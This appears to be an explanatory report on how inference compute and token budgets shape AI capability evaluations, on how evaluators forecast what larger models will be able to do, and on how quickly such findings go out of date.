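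With more inference compute, a model can work longer on one attempt, reasoning, running code and correcting its mistakes. It can also make several attempts, or several copies of it can work as a team. Teams help most with work that splits into independent parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of searching a ten-million-word text, which many copies could divide among themselves. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

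Long attempts need support from the testing software. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so UK AISI has the model replace older parts of its record with a summary, a process called compaction. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes tests in which the software also shows the agent how many tokens it has left. Without this information, an agent might submit a hasty answer with most of its budget unused, or run out of tokens halfway through a good plan.

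### A grid of training and inference compute

Evaluators can test several models at several budgets to see how the two kinds of compute interact. The invented scores below are for three models trained with the same recipe.

| Training compute | 100,000 tokens per task | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5% | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 20% | 30% | 36% |
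| 10^26 FLOP | 18% | 33% | 48% | 63% |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13 points at 100,000 tokens and by 50 points at 100 million. The middle model with 100 million tokens does slightly better than the largest with one million, so extra inference has made up for a tenfold difference in training compute. The smallest model can't catch up in this way because its score stops rising at 13%.

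The same number of tokens can cost more with one model than with another. A model with ten times the training compute might have about three times as many parameters, and so cost about three times as much per token. Evaluators who want to know what performance someone could afford should therefore also plot scores against dollars.

One set of long runs is enough to fill a whole row of the grid. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first produced a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. This shortcut is less reliable if agents can see their remaining budget, since an agent with 100 million tokens may plan differently from one with a million.

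*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides a small grid of this kind for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On UK AISI's 32-step network simulation, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. The models differ in training methods as well as compute, so the results don't separate their effects.

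Evaluators also need a rule for deciding whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log10(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as a plateau. If the largest model in the grid had solved 58.5% of tasks by 50 million tokens and 63% by 100 million, its remaining growth would be 4.5 / 0.301, or about 15 points.

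A model can easily pass the cutoff of 1 by chance, because the cutoff corresponds to a difference of only 0.3 points between the two budgets. On UK AISI's 71 hacking exercises, with five runs each, that difference is about one run out of 355. Evaluators should therefore report how many successes came late, along with the budget, what counts towards it and whether scores were still rising.

A plateau can also result from the design of the test. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model gave three equivalent answers in a row. On three of their five main benchmarks, most failed runs ended this way, before the models had used all their tokens. Software that more strongly encouraged the models to try new approaches might have raised those scores further.

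### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

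At a success rate of 1% per try, 230 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. At $10 per try, that costs $2,300, which is cheap for a valuable target.

The formula applies to a single task, not to an average over many. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solves the last group half the time, its average is 50%, and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success after ten tries. Calculating each group separately gives about 67%, because the tasks that GPT-5 never solves stay unsolved. Some of those tasks may still be solvable, since METR typically runs each task six times, and six failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

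Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise a success, and an imperfect check is much less useful when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only about one in six accepted answers is right.

Failed attempts can also have consequences. If each try at breaking into a network has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders who then end the attack, the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or 34%. If failures never alerted defenders, an attacker with unlimited tries would almost certainly succeed.

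McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on expert questions and from 50% to 78% on medical conversations. Someone with a medical question would usually not know which of ten answers to trust, so in practice they would get little of the gain on medical conversations. On command-line tasks, the score rose only from 66% to 72%, and splitting became worthwhile only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting, and a few did worse with it, because they make better use of one long run.

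### How scores have risen with token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with higher token limits than evaluators usually set. Some runs included feedback on whether each answer was correct. The last column below shows the average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the usual limit and the new one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, upper end (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
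|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

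TerminalBench scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores per tenfold increase in budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The TerminalBench gain looks small only because the two budgets are close together. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from 12 problems.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing models to submit more than one answer added 25 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for code, which people can run, but not for most open-ended questions.

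Hacking scores also rise with the token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

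The token budget also affects how fast the best models seem to improve. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Across models from the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. UK AISI had earlier estimated that task length doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that trend were 60% steeper, it would double about every 2.9 months.

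UK AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for some tests because the newest models it tests would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A low cap can therefore keep an old test useful for comparing models, but the scores understate what those models can do.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, UK AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed was roughly proportional to the time a person would take raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished the 32-step network simulation with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI also gives rough figures of millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's, which is about a thousandfold increase. This is inconsistent with its own formula, which gives at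 most about 40 times as many tokens for a 40-hour week as for an hour.

This relationship also helps explain why scores often rise by equal amounts each time the token budget doubles. If the numbers of tokens that tasks require are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling provides enough tokens for another equal share of the tasks. Scores stop rising when the remaining tasks need something that more tokens can't provide.

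McFadyen and colleagues report that newer models improve mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. However, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

### Do models differ in how well they use tokens?

Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest in a METR note of 5 December 2026 that models differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens. Becoming better at this could raise a model's benchmark scores even when its pretraining loss hardly changes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, calls the explanation a hypothesis and points out that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

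The note offers a possible explanation for why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026 without a matching change in capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly by using tokens better, and its 2026 models mainly through lower loss, the indexes could have risen steadily throughout.

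Evaluators could test this by running older and newer models with a small, fixed number of output tokens, so that skill in using extra tokens matters less. If the hypothesis is right, these scores should improve faster from early 2026, as the loss does. The gap between scores at low and high token budgets should also have widened most among the earlier models.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

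Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, treat a model's reasoning as a random search through a network of skills. They use this to explain why accuracy often rises in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute. If training compute has a similar effect, the simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

score = a + b × log10(training compute) + c × log10(inference compute)

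Here b is the number of points that ten times as much training compute adds, and c is the number that ten times as much inference compute adds. To make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, a user would have to multiply inference compute by 10^(b/c). If b is 15 and c is 10, that is a factor of about 32.

The formula assumes that extra inference adds the same number of points for every model and that neither trend flattens, but neither assumption holds in the invented grid. At the grid's low end, a tenfold increase in either training compute or inference compute, measured here in tokens, adds 5 points. Starting from there, the formula predicts 5 + (2 × 5) + (3 × 5), or 30%, for the largest model with 100 million tokens, but the grid has 63%. For the smallest model with the same number of tokens, the formula predicts 20%, and the actual score in the grid is 13%.

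Real results depart from the formula in the same ways. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early on the network simulation, apparently because it lacked the necessary skills. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues relate pretraining loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is close to a straight line only in the middle. The weighted sum may be accurate enough to estimate results between tested combinations of model and budget, but it predicts results poorly for much larger models or budgets.

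Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute can usually replace about 100 times as much training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a smaller figure for reasoning models, which matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute on three mathematics and science tests.

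The first of these estimates implies that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, could match one trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP on some tasks. Toby Ord warns in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that heavy use of inference compute after release could undermine rules based on training compute.

Running a small model for longer to match a large one saves compute overall only if the model is used few enough times. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, solves a problem in 10,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 10^16 FLOP. A model with 50 billion parameters, trained with 10^24 FLOP, needs 1,000 times as many tokens to match it, which takes 10^18 FLOP. Training the small model takes 9.9 × 10^25 fewer FLOP, but solving each problem takes 9.9 × 10^17 more. The small model therefore uses less compute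 overall only for the first 100 million problems. A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass that number, but an attacker with a few thousand targets would stay well below it.

More inference compute also can't give a model knowledge that it has no way to look up or work out. UK AISI finds the largest gains in areas such as programming, hacking and mathematics, where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes.

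### Choosing a budget

The budget for a test should reflect what the people who might use the model could spend. A run of up to 50 million tokens costs about $10, so a lone criminal could afford hundreds of attempts. A state could afford far more, so a developer worried about theft of the weights should test at higher budgets than one worried only about misuse by individuals. In an Epoch AI test where models must rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

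Comparisons with people should also account for cost. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks on which agents spend at most a few dollars per run. A person would probably take a few hours per task and cost hundreds of dollars.

Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In this invented example, it is lowest at 20 million tokens.

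| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 20 million | $4 | 10% | $40 |
| 50 million | $10 | 16% | $62.50 |

An attacker who can retry freely would get the most for their money from many runs of 20 million tokens, while one who expects the first failure to raise an alarm would choose a run of 50 million. Evaluators should test at 50 million tokens too, because some tasks may be impossible with less.

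Inference also gets cheaper after a test. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that its cost dropped by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, an attempt that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 in 18 months. If a model will stay in use that long, evaluators should test it with about ten times the budget that attackers can afford now. This matters most for models with downloadable weights.

Running every task at such a budget may be too expensive. UK AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to forecast results at large budgets from results at smaller ones. For example, if a model solves 30% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 35% with 10 million, adding 5 points per doubling gives a forecast of 50% with 80 million. Evaluators could then run a random sample of the tasks at 80 million tokens to check the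 forecast.

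## Predicting what larger models will be able to do

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that having a sense of this in advance can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Forecasters can often predict a larger model's pretraining loss to within 1%, but its score on a particular test is much harder to predict, and most published methods don't account for the gains from post-training.

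### The two-step method

The usual approach goes from compute to loss, and then from loss to a test score. In the first step, forecasters train several small models by the same recipe and fit a curve to their losses:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The rest of the loss is reducible, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as compute increases.

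This formula assumes that developers divide compute between parameters and data in the best proportion. If reducible loss falls as the power i of the parameters and the power k of the data, then according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) the exponent for compute is:

α = i × k / (i + k)

If the exponents are 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, about what DeepMind found in 2022, α is 0.15, and ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. If all the small models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the fit can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of data, and the forecast becomes unreliable for a large model with a different ratio. Developers often change the ratio because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run.

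The second step relates loss to the test score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (loss − m)))

Here m is the loss at which a model scores 50%, and k is now the steepness of the curve. For multiple-choice tests, forecasters first rescale the scores so that random guessing scores zero. Many also measure loss on the test's correct answers instead of on general text.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this step assumes both that average loss contains enough information to predict the score on every task and that the relationship between loss and score has this S shape.

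### A worked forecast with an error range

The numbers below are made up. Three small models take a 200-question test where guessing earns nothing, and the developer wants to predict how a model with ten times the compute of the largest will do.

| Training compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.60 | 0% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.30 | 3% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.09 | 20% |
| Forecast for 10^24 FLOP | 1.94 | 52% |

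The loss fell by 0.30 and then by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. Under the formula, the drop shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, so the next drop is 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.147 and the forecast loss is 1.943.

The second step is easier with scores converted to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), because this turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The log-odds are −3.48 for a score of 3% and −1.39 for 20%. They rose by 2.09 while the loss fell by 0.21, or by about 10 per unit of loss. At that rate, a further drop of 0.147 adds 1.46, which brings the log-odds to 0.08 and the score to 52%. The smallest model contributes almost nothing to this estimate, because many curves are compatible with a score of zero.

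If the loss forecast has a standard error of 0.02, or about 1%, its 95% range is 1.90 to 1.98, which corresponds to scores from 61% down to 42%. An error of 2% in the loss therefore produces an error of about ten points in the score.

The test scores add more uncertainty. A score of 3% on 200 questions is only six correct answers, so a few lucky guesses would change the slope a lot. In log-odds, the forecast equals 1.7 times the largest model's result minus 0.7 times the middle model's. Its standard error from sampling alone is:

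√(1.7² / (200 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.7² / (200 × 0.03 × 0.97)) ≈ 0.42

This gives a 95% range of 32% to 71%, or 30% to 73% including the uncertainty in the loss. If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, the forecast is too imprecise to show whether the model will need them. With 2,000 questions, the range due to sampling alone would narrow to 45% to 58%.

The true uncertainty is even larger, because these ranges depend on an assumed curve shape. If scores level off at 70% instead of 100%, the same two results lead to a forecast of 45%. Intervals for the first step can also be too narrow. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained the true losses of larger models only 61% of the time.

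### Fitting scores to compute directly

Some researchers skip the loss. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores to compute with a formula that has only two unknowns:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

In the made-up example, −ln(score) is 3.51 for the middle model and 1.61 for the largest, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.46. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 0.74, which corresponds to a forecast score of 48%, four percentage points below the two-step result.

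Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They think the two-step method did worse because its second step magnifies errors from the first, as it did in the worked example.

These were short extrapolations, and the largest run used only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The researchers also left out any run that scored less than five points above chance. In the made-up example, that rule would leave only one model, which isn't enough to fit a curve. The method therefore works best for abilities that small models already have, but small models often lack the dangerous abilities that safety teams worry about.

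The curves also depend on the training data. When the Apple team trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on several general question-answering tests kept rising with compute, but scores in programming and mathematics stayed near chance. A developer that adds data on a dangerous subject to its next training run can't rely on a trend from models trained without that data.

### Learning from other developers' models

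A forecaster with too few small models can use published benchmark scores. The forecaster first reduces each model's results on many benchmarks to one or a few numbers for general ability. Among models trained in the same way, general ability tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. Across models from different developers, the score on a new task tends to rise with general ability along an S-shaped curve, so hundreds of public models can help to fit that curve.

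Zhang and colleagues found that three such numbers accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the first rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous skill depends heavily on something other than general ability, compute will predict it poorly.

For a safety team, the near-ceiling described earlier is more useful than an average trend. Its curve has the form:

near-ceiling = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log10(C))))

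The fitting procedure counts a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so that 98% of models fall below the curve. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from a public leaderboard, and tested another 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising.

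This check covered only the range of compute that the two periods shared. It shows that the curve can remain accurate for a few months, but not that it holds for much larger models. Taking compute into account also improved the predictions less than one might expect. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

Comparing base models with post-trained ones helps in deciding which forecasts to trust. Base models already scored close to the ceiling on a broad knowledge test, but well below it in mathematics and instruction following. Results from small base models are therefore a better guide to what a larger model will know than to how well it will reason after post-training.

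Testing thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses a subset to test. It repeatedly picks the model that would improve the curve most for its cost, while keeping the choices spread across the range of compute. This recovered nearly the same curves for about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and for 5% on two of the benchmarks.

### Why single tasks are hard to predict

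On a multiple-choice test, a model's answer depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The probability of the right answer has tripled, and the loss on it has fallen, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five families of models. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right answer with the listed alternatives. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation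 further. The paper suggests forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, which might be possible because those also change with scale.

How predictable a model's performance is can depend as much on the details of the test or training recipe as on the test's subject. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. A different curve might predict some of the other 61%, but a forecaster would have to know which curve to use before seeing the large model's result.

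Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies the two-step method separately to 17 tasks, averages the results, and rescales them to predict a score that covers 22 tasks. For a model trained with about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, the forecast was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. But a capability threshold usually concerns one ability, and the forecast for that ability could be far off even when the forecast of the average is this accurate.

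### The dispute over sudden abilities

In the early 2020s, several research teams reported that small models scored close to zero on some tasks, while models above a certain size suddenly did well. Abilities that appear this way are called "emergent". If dangerous abilities are emergent, tests of small models may give no warning of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model must get every step of a long task right, steady progress on each step can look like a sudden gain, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task. Small tests can also make gains look sudden, because a model that can solve 0.5% of problems has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100. When researchers give partial credit or use many more questions, they often find a smooth trend.

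This reply explains many of the graphs, but it only partly removes the safety problem. An attacker gains little from 15 correct steps out of 20 if the last five are essential, so the sudden rise in completed attacks would be real. Evaluators can use partial credit to anticipate that rise only if they know in advance which steps to measure. There is also evidence that some sudden improvements are genuine. Krajewski and colleagues cite research in which performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then began to improve.

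More recent work has tried to make useful measurements on models that score zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford (2026) gave models hints of adjustable strength. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Scores rose smoothly as the hints became stronger, even for models that could solve almost nothing alone. The researchers fitted one curve relating scores to both compute and hint strength, then used it to predict a larger model's score with no hint.

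Delphi is a series of models trained by one recipe at many scales. Using Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, the third method predicted a 10^23 FLOP model's score on school mathematics problems to within three points of the actual 25.9%. The prediction from a standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several series of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

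A useful hint has to reveal differences between models that all score zero. Giving the models the answer 30% of the time would raise all their scores to 30% and add no information. Results also depended on training each small model several times from different random starting points. With only one run at most scales, the average error for Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

The method needs correct solutions, which may not exist for tasks beyond any human expert's ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues also did not try it on dangerous tasks. They suggest that evaluators could start a model partway through a successful attempt at a long task. In UK AISI's 32-step attack, for example, a model that never finishes from the first step might finish from step 25. If larger models could finish from earlier and earlier steps, evaluators might be able to use the trend to estimate when one would complete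 the whole attack.

### How past forecasts turned out

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known early success. Before training ended, the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It applied a formula much like the Apple team's to the average logarithm of the pass rate, and the prediction was accurate. However, OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems, and Krajewski and colleagues note that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the overall trend was smooth. The forecast was therefore strongest where smaller models already had some success.

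The Delphi models, trained by the open research project Marin, provide a more recent test of both steps. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a forecast registered in advance predicted the final loss of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. In the worked example above, an error of that size would change the forecast score by only about one point.

Predicting a score from the loss was harder. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone, the method predicted a score of almost zero on the mathematics problems and missed by 16 to 24 points. The small models had all scored too low to show where the S-shaped curve would rise. Marin avoided this problem by fitting the second step to stronger models from other developers. A company training the most capable model yet couldn't do that, because no stronger model would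 exist. The Stanford team found that even with the outside models, small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the predicted score, because the 10^23 FLOP model was close to the steepest part of the curve.

For AI agents, forecasters have often used release dates instead of compute because developers publish few compute figures. In early 2025, researchers compared six methods on 38 models and chose one that predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and that simpler agents would score 54%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81%, and Opus 4.6 scored about the same in February 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists no further milestone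 on this test until April.

The forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. That is fairly accurate for a year ahead, but it is a single result on a test that developers were working hard to improve on. A company also can't use a trend based on dates to predict what it would gain by using ten times as much compute in its next run, because the trend combines the effects of compute, better methods and better software around the model.

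### How a capability index is fitted

Another way to look for surprises is to combine many benchmarks into one score and see whether a new model departs from the trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

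For example, a model with a capability of 150 would score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and 27% on one with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope. Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. The original fit covered about 200 models and 40 benchmarks.

The index can compare models that were given different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C were both tested on a harder one, the fit can compare A with C. This lets the index continue after older tests saturate. The zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

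To check a new model, evaluators fit a line to the scores of earlier leading models and extend it to the new model's release date. Anthropic did this with its own version of the index, the AECI. A line through eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was about 1.0 point above it, or just under one month of progress.

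Anthropic considered the gap for Opus 4.7 to be within the normal error of the trend. But Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so wasn't Anthropic's most capable model, which means its result doesn't show that the frontier had returned to its old pace. The result for Mythos Preview could reflect a lasting speedup, or a single jump from one unusually large training run, after which scores might rise at the old rate from a higher level. Evaluators would need several later models to tell which. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months.

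Epoch AI tests for such changes by fitting eight kinds of curve to older results and checking which best predicts the next six months. On three of its four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so the data don't determine how fast progress will be. A forecast based only on the older models would have missed the change.

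The distances between models on an index are less certain than their order. The distances depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that differs only in difficulty and slope, so a gain of 5.8 points may not mean the same improvement at 130 as at 160. Developers can also raise a model's index by training it for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks, without improving it as much at other work.

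An index can also miss a rise in one dangerous skill if the model's other scores change little. It is therefore more useful for flagging a model for closer tests than for clearing one. When two measures both show that progress has sped up, evaluators should check whether the measures share data. Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the benchmarks in the ECI, so the two are not fully independent.

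## How long a result holds, and whether loss is a better measure

Capability tests and forecasts describe models trained with the methods available at the time. If evaluators test the strongest models trained with about 10^25 FLOP and none can break into a guarded network, "models of 10^25 FLOP lack this ability" is a fair summary of the results. That summary becomes less reliable as algorithms, data and post-training improve, because developers get a better model from the same compute. OpenAI has proposed tracking pretraining loss instead. Loss falls when pretraining methods improve, even if compute stays the same.

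### Why findings about compute go out of date

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and scores 129 on Epoch AI's capability index. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much, and scores 133. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so V3 may be no better than Llama, and part of its advantage comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which was not new. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn the same base model into R1, which scored 140 in January 2025. An estimate based on Llama that a score of 140 required more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have been wrong within six months.

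Effective compute is meant to account for such gains. It is the raw compute multiplied by the improvement in training methods since some reference date. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has the effective compute of a 9 × 10^25 FLOP run in 2024. The compute needed for a given ability falls at the same rate. With a yearly gain of g, after t years it is:

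compute needed = original compute / g^t

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. This estimate depends heavily on the yearly rate.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
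| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to estimate how long a result will hold. Suppose they have good evidence that an ability needs at least four times the effective compute of today's best 10^25 FLOP models. If the effective compute of models that size grows threefold a year, it will reach that level in ln 4 / ln 3 years, or about 15 months. If it grows sixfold a year, it will take about nine months.

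Real gains are less steady than this. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, but by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. An expiry date calculated in summer 2024 from the slower trend would have been much too late. Gains also vary between abilities. A developer that adds hacking exercises to its training may improve its model's hacking far more than you would expect from its general efficiency figures.

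### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Estimates of the yearly gain in compute efficiency range from about twofold to sixfold, partly because researchers measure different things. The familiar threefold figure comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and other researchers, who fitted a scaling law with an added term for time to results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8-fold, a year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Because they measured loss, their estimate leaves out improvements in post-training.

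In December 2025, Ho and colleagues arrived at about sixfold a year by using a capability index instead of loss. They combined the scores of leading models with the compute used to train them, and estimated how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. A simple version of the calculation is:

score = a + b × log10(training compute) + s × year

If ten times as much compute adds b points, and a year of better methods adds s points at fixed compute, the yearly efficiency gain is 10^(s/b). With the invented values b = 9 and s = 7, the gain is 10^(7/9), or 6.0.

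The yearly efficiency gain is hard to estimate because compute and methods have improved together. If the compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, the example's scores rise by 9 × 0.70 + 7, or 13.3 points a year. Setting b to 12 and s to 4.9 gives the same rise, but a yearly efficiency gain of only 2.6. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only with models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their time.

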